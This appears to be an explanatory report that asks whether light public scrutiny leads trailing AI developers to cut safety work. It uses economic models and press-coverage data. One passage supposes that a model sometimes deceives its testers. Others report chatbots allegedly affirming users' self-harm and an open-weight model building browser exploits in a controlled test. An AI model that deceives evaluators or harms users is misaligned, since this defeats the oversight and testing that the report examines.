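# Uneven public scrutiny of leading and trailing AI developers

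## What does it mean to say that some AI developers are watched more than others?

Dozens of companies train large general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software that writes code or does office work. Newspapers, customers and governments follow some of these companies closely and barely notice others. One worry is that closely watched companies have a reason to be careful, while companies that few people watch can save time and money on safety with little risk of being found out. This report calls that worry the displacement claim, the claim that uneven scrutiny moves safety cutting to developers that few people watch. Safety cutting means skipping, shortening or weakening tests, safeguards or disclosures to save time or money.

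Visibility is how likely outsiders are to notice what a developer does. Public scrutiny is narrower, and means critical examination of a developer's conduct by the press, users, researchers or regulators. A company can be highly visible but receive little scrutiny. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. This was an enormous amount of attention, but traders who sold American shares that week did not need to know whether or how DeepSeek had tested its model.

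### Who does the watching, and what it can cost

The press, users and regulators scrutinize a company. Its reputational penalty is what it then loses in users, revenue, staff, investment or political goodwill.

Press coverage mostly hurts a company indirectly, by leading readers to cancel subscriptions, investors to hesitate or politicians to take the matter up. ByteDance, which most people outside China know only for TikTok, faced this kind of pressure in 2026 over its video generator, Seedance. According to Gul, a realistic generated clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting went viral, major studios threatened legal action, US senators called for an end to the model, and ByteDance paused the global rollout. A company that is little known as an AI developer therefore cannot count on staying that way once its product spreads.

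Users can leave, complain or sue. Plaintiffs have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and other companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report in which experts grade AI companies on safety. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The amount of this scrutiny a company receives depends heavily on how many users it has. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in ten million each week. A service with a billion weekly users will produce a hundred cases a week, while a service with a million will produce one every ten weeks. The two services are equally careful, but only the larger one will be constantly in the news. A count of scandals is therefore poor evidence of how careful a company is unless it is divided by the number of users.

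Regulators can demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market, and governments are also large customers. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive that cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic had also forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The Future of Life Institute reports all of these events, but none of them was a penalty for skimping on tests. The Commerce Department seems to have acted because of what the models could do. Scrutiny can therefore hurt a developer without penalizing carelessness, whereas the displacement claim requires that carelessness be penalized.

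### What there is to see

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's safety work comes from the developer's own documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report on the testing of a particular model, which the company publishes with that model. A reader who has both can check whether the reported testing matches what the company committed to in its framework. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

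This makes companies hard to compare. The same report criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta for weakening or voiding earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain dangers. Critics could spot these changes because the pledges were in writing. A developer without a framework has no pledge to weaken, and it can run fewer tests this year than last without leaving a public record. The known cases of companies cutting back on safety will therefore tend to involve those that publish the most, whether or not they are cutting the most.

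Openness can also concern the model itself. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are mostly closed, and customers reach them only through a service that the company or its partners control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) as open-weight developers. Open source is a stricter standard that also requires openness about how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

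Open weights make some kinds of scrutiny easier. Any researcher with enough computing power can test the finished model without asking permission. But releasing the weights doesn't reveal how the company tested the model beforehand, and once people have copies, the company can't recall them or see how they are used. Open-weight models can still do harm even when better models exist. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

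### Four ways of leading

People call an AI company "leading" because it has the most capable models, has the most users, earns the most, or is widely known. These criteria rank companies differently. Here, a leading developer is one at or near the front in model capability, and a trailing developer is one whose best models are months or more behind, whatever its size or fame.

Only a few companies lead in AI capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in the autumn of 2026, and by late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, placed OpenAI's best public model level with Anthropic's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the closest Gemini had been to the lead since February. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among these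 three companies.

How far the others trail depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. All of these comparisons use public models, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

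User counts are harder to compare because each company counts differently. OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google and Meta report monthly users and build their assistants into apps that billions of people already had, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Using one method for several apps, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million (Google's own figure that month was 900 million) and Claude had 245 million. The gap is wider when measured by activity. ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The closest measure for DeepSeek is website traffic, with about 328 million visits in October against roughly 6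 billion for ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026).

Ranking by revenue reverses the order of the top two, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a company filing with the US securities regulator cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. They give a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, so Anthropic was also ahead in the summer.

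The trailing developers for which figures exist have much lower revenue than the leading ones. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* gives figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek, but warns that Chinese companies do not always explain whether they mean recurring revenue or a run rate.

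There is no agreed measure of fame, though counts of press coverage come close. The last column below is a rough judgement. A dash means no comparable figure is at hand.

| Developer and models | Capability | Users | Revenue | Fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US), GPT | At the front | 1.2 billion weekly | Over $40 billion a year (August) | Household name through ChatGPT |
| Anthropic (US), Claude | At the front | About 245 million monthly (May) | About $81 billion a year (October) | Rose quickly in 2026 |
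| Google (US), Gemini | Near the front | Over 1 billion monthly | Mostly advertising | Household name through search |
| Meta (US), Llama and Muse | Trailing | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | Mostly advertising | Household name through Facebook |
| xAI (US), Grok | Trailing | 117 million monthly (March) | — | Famous through Elon Musk |
| Mistral (France) | Trailing | — | — | Best known in Europe |
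| DeepSeek (China) | Trailing | 328 million site visits (October) | About $70 million (January–July) | Famous since early 2025 |
| Alibaba (China), Qwen | Trailing | — | Mostly retail and cloud | Famous for retail, less so for its models |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi | About three months behind | — | Over $300 million a year (June) | Familiar to people who follow AI |
| Z.ai (China), GLM | Trailing | — | About $1.6 billion a year (August) | Familiar to people who follow AI |

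A developer can be "leading" in capability, revenue, size or fame, and several rows of the table show that these don't always go together. Meta and xAI are trailing developers, but almost everyone has heard of them. Moonshot is only about three months behind the frontier, yet Anthropic's revenue run rate in October was some 270 times Moonshot's in June, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade Moonshot. Gul remarks that the internationally known Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai) are minor players next to giants such as Alibaba and Tencent.

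A developer's public visibility can also change quickly. Similarweb's estimate of monthly users for Claude's mobile app, quoted by The News in Data, rose from 9 million in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Anthropic was already among the leading developers at the start of that year, but the general public had little reason to know its name. A stock-market listing changes visibility too. Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares in November, and outsiders learned from the filing that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

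### The displacement claim in four steps

Put as an argument, the displacement claim runs as follows.

1. The press, users and regulators examine leading developers more closely than trailing ones. This would be wrong if trailing developers drew as much critical coverage, as many complaints per user and as many official demands, or if scrutiny went to famous companies whether or not they were ahead.

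2. Close examination makes it more expensive to cut safety. It would count against this if companies lost nothing much after outsiders exposed their failures, or if careful companies lost as much as careless ones.

3. Trailing developers therefore cut safety more. Evidence that they test, safeguard and disclose as much as leading developers did for models of the same strength would tell against this.

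4. The cause is low visibility and not something else. If famous trailing developers cut as deeply as obscure ones, or if shortage of money, haste to catch up or the law at home accounted for the difference, this step would fail.

The models compared in step 3 must be of the same strength because a weaker model can do less damage and so may need fewer tests. It would therefore be unfair to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro to the testing that Claude Fable 5.2 received. The fairer comparison is with Claude Fable 5.1, whose score Kimi K3.1 Pro matched.

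The word "moves" is also ambiguous. If scrutiny made the leading developers more careful and left the others unchanged, a gap would open up and the trailing developers would account for a larger share of all safety cutting. But none of the cutting would have moved, and there would be less of it in total. Cutting moves in the full sense only if trailing developers do more of it than they would have done had nobody been watching the leaders. That could happen if, say, customers who disliked the leaders' new safeguards switched to companies without them. A gap between leading and trailing developers is compatible with both cases, but they call for different remedies. Watching more companies is the right response if there is only a gap, but if cutting moves, pressure on the leaders is partly self-defeating.

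Step 4 is the hardest to test because obscurity usually coincides with other traits. A little-known developer is often also poorer or later, or answers to a different government. The useful cases are developers that have some of these traits without the others. xAI is behind but famous. Alibaba is rich, but its models are less famous than DeepSeek's. Anthropic in the summer of 2025 was near the front but had few users. If low visibility makes developers less careful, Anthropic should have been less careful then than it was a year later, and xAI should be more careful than a company that nobody has heard of.

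## Why might a developer that few people watch spend less on safety?

Suppose a developer cares only about money and has to decide whether to pay for proper safety work on a model before selling it. It earns *b* if customers adopt the model, and the safety work costs *c*. If it skips the work, outsiders expose this with probability *d*, and a share *x* of customers then refuse the model.

A careful developer makes *b* − *c*. A careless one makes *b* if nobody finds out and loses the share *x* of that if somebody does, which comes to *b* − *d*·*x*·*b* on average. Safety therefore pays only if

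*d* · *x* · *b* > *c*

The left side is the revenue that a careless developer can expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves. Let *b* be 0.4, *c* 0.1 and *x* 0.5, in any unit of money. If *d* is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 and the developer does better to pay for safety. If *d* is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.04 and it does better to cut safety spending. The two developers are equally greedy and sell to the same sort of users, and they differ only in *d*, how likely outsiders are to notice what they do.

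This is the core of the argument for the displacement claim. But visibility affects only *d*, and the other three quantities also vary between developers. A developer that outsiders watch closely (*d* = 0.8) but that earns half as much (*b* = 0.2) can expect to lose 0.08, so it also cuts safety spending. Much of the cost of testing a model is the same whether a million people will use it or a billion, so small developers may find that safety spending isn't worth it even when they are closely watched.

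### When users choose whether to follow the news

The simple condition treats *x* as fixed and assumes that reports never wrongly accuse a careful developer. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) drop both assumptions in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* In each round of their model, a developer offers a user a safe or an unsafe product, and the user adopts or refuses it.

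Users have four strategies. They can refuse everything, adopt everything, follow a news outlet that investigates developers, or follow one that doesn't. The investigating outlet judges a developer correctly with probability *q*, and following it costs the user *k*. The other outlet is free and its recommendations are coin flips. A user gains *g* from a safe product and loses *h* from an unsafe one. In slightly simplified notation, the average payoffs are:

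| User's strategy | Safe product: user gets | Safe product: developer gets | Unsafe product: user gets | Unsafe product: developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | −*c* | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everything | *g* | *b* − *c* | −*h* | *b* |
| Follow the free outlet | 0.5*g* | 0.5*b* − *c* | −0.5*h* | 0.5*b* |
| Follow the investigating outlet | *qg* − *k* | *qb* − *c* | −(1 − *q*)*h* − *k* | (1 − *q*)*b* |

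Both groups learn by imitation, so strategies that earn more than average spread.

In the first three rows users treat safe and unsafe developers alike, and a developer that pays for safety gets nothing for its money. Only followers of the investigating outlet tell the two apart. A safe developer wins a share *q* of them and an unsafe one wins 1 − *q*. If *x* is now the share of users who follow that outlet, safety pays when

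(2*q* − 1) · *x* · *b* > *c*

The factor 2*q* − 1, which replaces *d*, is the chance of a correct verdict minus the chance of a wrong one. With *b* and *c* as above and *q* at 0.9, the developer gains from spending on safety when *x* exceeds 0.3125. With *q* at 0.6, the left side is at most 0.08, so the developer never gains from that spending, even if every user follows the reports.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give all developers the same *q*. This report applies their condition to developers with unequal visibility, which they did not test. If half of users follow the reports, a developer that reporters know well (*q* = 0.9) gains 0.16 in revenue by being safe, while one they know poorly (*q* = 0.6) gains 0.04. For a developer that nobody investigates, reports are no more accurate than coin flips, and being safe adds no revenue. In the three real cases that motivate the paper, the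 companies that changed something after bad press were all household names (Google, Apple and OpenAI).

The share of users who follow the news also changes. With *q* = 0.9, *g* = 0.4, *h* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.05 (values from the paper's simulations), it follows from the table that paying for reports beats blind adoption only while fewer than about 88% of developers are safe. Above that level, the fee and the occasional false warning outweigh the protection a user gets. Users then stop following the reports, developers start cutting back on safety, and the resulting harm leads users to follow the reports again. In the simulations, this cycle repeats without end.

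Unsafe development can also become permanent in the model. With the same values, once fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, a user does better to refuse AI altogether than to pay for reports about it. Safe developers then bear the cost of safety without having any customers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from 1,172,286 different starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them collapsed into a state where every developer is unsafe and no user adopts AI. That figure is a share of points on a grid, not the probability of a collapse in the real world. The collapse also depends on a technical assumption. When they simulated 50 developers and 100 users who occasionally tried a strategy at random, the population left that state and reached high levels of safety and adoption.

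Safe development also broke down, with *q* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.4, when safety cost more than about 0.25 or good reporting cost more than about 0.35. The model is limited to harm to the user, so nobody in it has a selfish reason to refuse a product that works well for its owner but endangers strangers. Many of the most serious worries about AI involve this kind of harm to others.

### Why reporters may leave small developers alone

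Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, ask when journalists and other commentators would bother to investigate. Commentators in their model gain credit for a correct recommendation and suffer embarrassment for a wrong one, but only in so far as users follow them. One who investigates is always right, while one who doesn't is sometimes wrong. Investigating pays if

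share of users who follow × chance that an uninvestigated report is wrong × (credit + embarrassment) > cost of investigating

Suppose the chance of error is one half, and credit and embarrassment are worth 1 each. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile when more than half of users follow the reports, but one that costs 5 is never worthwhile.

This model doesn't distinguish between famous and obscure developers either, but it suggests why coverage would be uneven. Examining an AI model from a little-known company takes about as much work as examining ChatGPT, but far fewer readers use it and hardly anyone will notice a mistake. Reporters who follow their incentives will therefore leave *d* low for developers with few users, even if they have no bias in those developers' favour.

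It also suggests how safety cutting could shift from leading developers to trailing ones, rather than just being more common among the trailing ones. If reporters and researchers have a fixed number of hours, each hour they spend on OpenAI is one they can't spend on another developer, so closer scrutiny of the leaders lowers *d* for the rest. If total coverage grows instead, the others have no new reason to cut safety.

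Regulators react to the press too. In a model, Balabanova and colleagues found that when commentators report accurately on developers, regulators stop paying for enforcement. Users already avoid every unsafe product, so a regulator who enforces the rules spends money and catches nobody. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, regulators kept enforcing the rules in most conditions. The researchers also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles, and the simulated regulators again declined to enforce when commentators investigated developers. The prompts spelled out every payoff, so this result is weak evidence about real regulators. But a plausible danger is that good coverage of a few famous companies could convince regulators that the industry is under control, and obscure developers would then escape both the press and the regulator.

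### Newcomers must earn trust

Companies sell for years, so a careless developer risks future sales as well as current ones. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that a firm keeps its quality up only if the future profits it would lose exceed the one-time gain from cheating. The firm therefore needs to sell above cost. If it sells at cost, it has no future profit to lose and will cheat even if every customer immediately hears of every deception.

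Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates the profit margin a firm needs for maintaining quality to be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $10 a year to serve a customer with proper safety work and $6 without, and the interest rate is 5%. If customers always discover after a year that the firm has cut safety work, a margin of 20 cents is enough, which is 5% of the $4 the firm could save. If they discover it in any given year only with probability *d*, the firm needs 20 cents divided by *d*, which is 25 cents at *d* = 0.8 and $1 at *d* = 0.2. A developer that few people watch can still find safety work worthwhile, but at the lower probability it needs four times the margin. Trailing developers that compete on price or give their models away would struggle to earn that much.

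Size also reduces what a firm gains by cheating. Klein and Leffler note that people who buy from a large firm are more likely to have friends and relatives who buy from it too, so news of cheating spreads sooner.

So far this favours the displacement claim, but the same theory also gives newcomers a reason to be especially careful. In Shapiro's market, customers expect the worst of a firm they don't know and will pay it only $6. To build a good reputation, a newcomer must first deliver the $10 service at a loss of $4 per customer. The later margin makes up for this loss, since 20 cents a year for ever is worth exactly $4 at 5% interest. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, therefore treats the margin as compensation for investing in reputation. A new developer has to prove itself before large customers will trust it, while an established one can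 rely on its reputation for a time.

However, this works only if customers can see the newcomer's care. If nobody examines its model, spending the $4 does not improve its reputation, and the newcomer does better to stay at the cheap end of the market. An obscure developer would therefore have to make itself visible first, perhaps by paying a respected outside group to test its models and publish the results.

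Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) argue in *Reputation for Quality* that whether newcomers or established firms try harder also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. By reputation they mean the market's belief that a firm's quality is high. Firms with poor reputations work hardest when customers learn mainly from breakthroughs, because they have the most to gain. If customers learn mainly from breakdowns, firms with good reputations work hardest because they have the most to lose, and firms with poor ones may give up. News about AI safety is mostly about breakdowns, since a chatbot's refusal to help a criminal doesn't make headlines. This seems to support the displacement claim, though a little-known developer isn't the same as one with a poor reputation.

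Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also describe how a trusted firm can let its effort slip. When each piece of news is inconclusive and quality costs little to maintain, customers barely revise a settled good opinion, so the firm gains little by working to keep it.

### Leaders may have little to lose

Some users can't easily leave. A business that has built its software around one company's model may read a damning report and stay, as may someone with years of conversations stored in one app. This lowers *x* in the simple condition. A leading developer with *d* at 0.8 and *x* at 0.3 can expect to lose 0.096 by cutting safety spending, which is just less than the 0.1 it saves. A small developer with *d* at only 0.4, but whose customers can switch in an afternoon (*x* = 0.9), can expect to lose 0.144, which is more than the 0.1 saved, so it has the stronger reason to keep spending on safety.

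Not every user has to be ready to leave, though. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which builds on Klein and Leffler's model, points out that a few discerning customers can be enough to keep quality up if the firm wants their business. With *d* at 0.8, the leader in the example needs just under a third of its users to be discerning.

Developers who expect a short race for a decisive prize have little reason to fear for their reputation, whether they are ahead or behind. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless developers move faster, but outsiders may catch them in any round and cost them that round's revenue. The revenue at stake in a round is 4 and the final prize is 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so losing a round's revenue hardly matters. If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, careless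 developers dominate unless carelessness carries more than about a 78% risk of a ruinous setback. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the likelihood of detection becomes one of the main influences on how developers behave.

Rivals can do some of the watching. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers that can slow down careless ones, for instance by reporting them to the media or the authorities, but lose some of their own speed in doing so. If both sides slow down equally and the penalty is harsh enough to stop the careless developer altogether, safe conduct wins wherever it is better for everyone, but the careful developer stops too. A leading company might accept that to stop a close competitor, but would be unlikely to accept it to stop one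 that is a year behind.

### Developers that cannot pay for the damage

Victims can sue, and courts can award far more than a company would lose in cancelled subscriptions. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this does little to deter a firm with few assets. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they own. His corporate example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

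Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $10 million of expected damage, so the developer ought to run it. If developers must pay for any accident they cause, one with $2 billion in assets will run the test. One with $100 million won't, because it can lose at most $100 million, so the test reduces its expected loss by only $1 million. The calculation would be the same even if everyone knew the developer had skipped the test.

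The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Running the test then removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, rather than half of it. A developer with $300 million would save $6 million by running the test, so it would run it. If it were liable regardless of care, it would save only $3 million and skip the test. The developer with $100 million would skip it under either rule.

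Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a defendant who escapes detection from one who can't pay, two cases that earlier writers had often run together. Small AI developers may be both. More press coverage makes a developer easier to find, but doesn't increase its ability to pay. Insurance can help if the insurer can check how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly. But Shavell observes that poor firms have little reason to buy it. A firm with $30,000 in assets and a possible liability of $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of its premium on covering losses it would never have had to pay. Shavell (2005) therefore examines requirements to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets.

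*When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* shows that a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes may overspend on making accidents less likely. It may also neglect measures that would make them less severe, because others bear part of the loss. An AI developer in this position might test heavily before release but prepare little for limiting the damage afterwards.

The difference in how strongly liability deters rich and poor developers narrows again for the very worst accidents. No AI company could pay for many trillions of dollars in damage, so by this argument even the largest would be hard to deter.

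### Accidents too rare to teach anyone

For reputation to discourage carelessness, customers have to find out about it reasonably soon. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a delay. Shapiro's 1980 paper lists conditions that make the problem worse, including infrequent purchases, slow detection and features that are hard to judge even after purchase, of which Shapiro's example is safety.

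In an extreme case, carelessness comes to light only through a rare catastrophe. If that happens in one year out of a hundred, the developer in the earlier example would need a margin of $20 on a service that costs $10 to provide. Customers can't learn much from a clean record either. If carelessness brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, a careless developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99.5% for a developer half as dangerous.

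Press coverage of accidents can't do much to discourage carelessness about catastrophic risks, however famous the developer. Outsiders would have to examine the developer's precautions, including what it tested for, what it found and how it responded. The developer holds most of this information.

### When disclosure is punished

One developer may test its model thoroughly, find that it sometimes deceives its testers, and publish the result, while another developer never runs the test. Reporters can then write an alarming story about the first model but have nothing to write about the second, even if the second model deceives people more often.

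Let *f* be the probability that reports turn attentive users away from a careful developer. Being careful and open then pays only if

(*d* − *f*) · *x* · *b* > *c*

In the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, *f* is 1 − *q*, the outlet's rate of honest error, but disclosure can push *f* much higher. If *f* is 0.5 for the careful, open developer and *d* is 0.2 for the careless, silent one, the left side comes to −0.06 with the earlier values of *x* and *b*, which means the careful developer has spent money on safety and also lost customers.

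Written promises can also draw criticism, as the weakened pause pledges did. Regulators can add to the penalty if they mainly investigate companies that report their own incidents.

A developer that expects this treatment can cut back on safety in two ways. It can keep testing but stop publishing the results, which leaves outsiders with less information but may leave users as safe as before. Or it can stop running tests that might produce embarrassing results, so that there is nothing to leak or turn up in a lawsuit. The temptation is greatest for the most visible companies, because bad news about them travels furthest. Scrutiny could therefore make leading developers less careful, contrary to the assumption behind the displacement claim.

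Users could remove the penalty by treating a developer's silence as a bad sign, as a lender does when a borrower won't show any accounts. They would need to know which tests the developer could have run but didn't. Large business customers may find out before signing a contract, but someone trying a free app from an unfamiliar company probably won't.

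## Do the press and users pay more attention to leading developers?

By 2026, the press and users did pay more attention to leading developers. In a large count of news about AI companies from the first half of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google drew more than half of the coverage. Coverage matched developers' positions much less closely in 2025, when the press wrote little about Anthropic, although it was already near the front, and wrote more about DeepSeek's models than about Google's Gemini. Much of this coverage was also friendly, which gives a developer no reason to be careful.

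### Who the press writes about

CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and communications advice, studied 12,000 articles that 500 major news outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. Its summary, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, reports that OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic had 4%. By product, ChatGPT had 36%, DeepSeek 19%, Gemini 11% and Claude 4%. CARMA presents the product figures as shares of all coverage, while Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* describes them as shares of coverage of AI products. The ratios between products are the same either way.

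DeepSeek's 19% seems to reflect its sudden arrival more than close scrutiny of the company. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade publication, looked at a week of coverage from that time and found that 35% of the stories about DeepSeek also mentioned OpenAI and 25% mentioned the chipmaker Nvidia. Many of these stories probably covered DeepSeek as a challenger to American companies, although government bans on DeepSeek also made news.

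Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated CARMA's study with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. OpenAI's share barely changed, at 21%, but Anthropic rose from eighth place to second with 17%, just ahead of Google with 16%. xAI had 6%, Meta 4%, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business 2% each. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral were not among the fifteen companies ranked, the last of which had 1%.

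Capability alone can't explain Anthropic's rise, which Sanchis attributes to its public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Personal fame also affects coverage. Elon Musk accounted for 30% of the coverage of AI leaders in early 2026, slightly more than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, even though Musk's company, xAI, was behind. The share for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rose from 4% in 2025 to 17%.

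Both studies cover large outlets. Specialist publications may follow small developers more closely, and their readers include engineers who choose which model a business will use. CARMA's figures are therefore a better guide to what the general public reads than to what well-informed customers know.

### How much of the coverage is critical

An article about OpenAI's latest fundraising counts towards the company's share of press coverage, and so does an investigation of its safety testing. In CARMA's 2025 study, 57% of AI coverage was positive and 13% was negative. In the first half of 2026, positive coverage fell to 47% and negative coverage rose to 28%.

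These percentages describe AI coverage as a whole, but they allow a rough comparison between companies. If OpenAI's coverage in 2026 was as negative as the average, critical articles about OpenAI made up about 5.9% of all company coverage. DeepSeek's entire share was 2%, so it would have received less criticism than OpenAI even if every article about it was negative. xAI could have matched OpenAI only if nearly all of its coverage was negative. Sanchis reports that xAI's coverage was noticeably more negative than other companies', because of controversies over its chatbot Grok, regulation and Musk. A famous trailing developer can evidently attract considerable criticism, but obscure ones hardly appear in the coverage.

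Audits and testing also grew from 6% of the coverage of AI governance in 2025 to 17% in early 2026. According to Sanchis, a main reason for coverage of safety commitments was scrutiny of whether leading developers were keeping them. This is the most direct support in CARMA's work for the first step of the displacement claim, because it concerns critical examination of safety and not just mentions of a developer's name.

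Chief executives and other senior managers made up 55% of the commentators in the 2026 study, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks. Coverage with comments from chief executives was the most positive.

This pattern predates ChatGPT. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices in the established press. Nielsen concludes that reporters often take claims about AI at face value, though most of the studies reviewed predate the chatbot boom.

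A later study, *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, covers the first year of that boom. Xian, Li and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023. Most were neutral or positive, while articles on regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. However, about 12% of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute companies' press releases, and including them makes press coverage look more positive than it was.

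Even intense coverage may have little to do with safety work. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* finds that American cable news gave OpenAI and Altman the most attention when the board briefly removed Altman in 2023. The Columbia Journalism Review's 2023 article *How the media is covering ChatGPT* quotes the media-ethics specialist Subramaniam Vincent, who said coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do.

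### Adjusting for size

Coverage, like a count of scandals, has to be compared with the number of users. In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and Google reported about 650 million monthly users for Gemini. Dividing each product's 2025 share of coverage by these numbers gives 4.5 percentage points per 100 million users for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini. ChatGPT therefore seems to have had 2.7 times as much coverage per user as Gemini.

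That overstates the gap, because ChatGPT's count is weekly and the other is monthly. Someone who opens ChatGPT in two weeks out of four is a monthly user but appears in only half of the weekly counts, so ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher than 800 million. If it was 1 billion, ChatGPT had 3.6 points per 100 million users, and the gap shrinks to 2.1 times. To close the gap, ChatGPT would have needed about 2.1 billion monthly users, nearly twice Sensor Tower's estimate for May 2026. So ChatGPT got more coverage than its size would suggest, though probably not 2.7 times as much.

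The 2026 figures look quite different. The table shows each company's share of coverage in the first half of the year divided by its chatbot's monthly users. The first three user figures are Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026. xAI's figure is from March 2026 and Meta's is from May 2025, so those two rows are less reliable.

| Company | Share of coverage | Monthly users | Points per 100 million users |
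|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% | 1.1 billion | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 245 million | 6.9 |
| Google | 16% | 662 million | 2.4 |
| xAI | 6% | 117 million | 5.1 |
| Meta | 4% | 1 billion | 0.4 |

Anthropic had more than three times as much coverage per user as OpenAI. Some of this gap exists because much of Anthropic's business comes from companies, which a count of app users largely misses. Google's figure is too high because news about its search engine or cloud business counts towards its share of coverage but not towards Gemini's users. Still, the table shows no sign that the press singles out the company with the most users or goes easy on a developer because it is behind.

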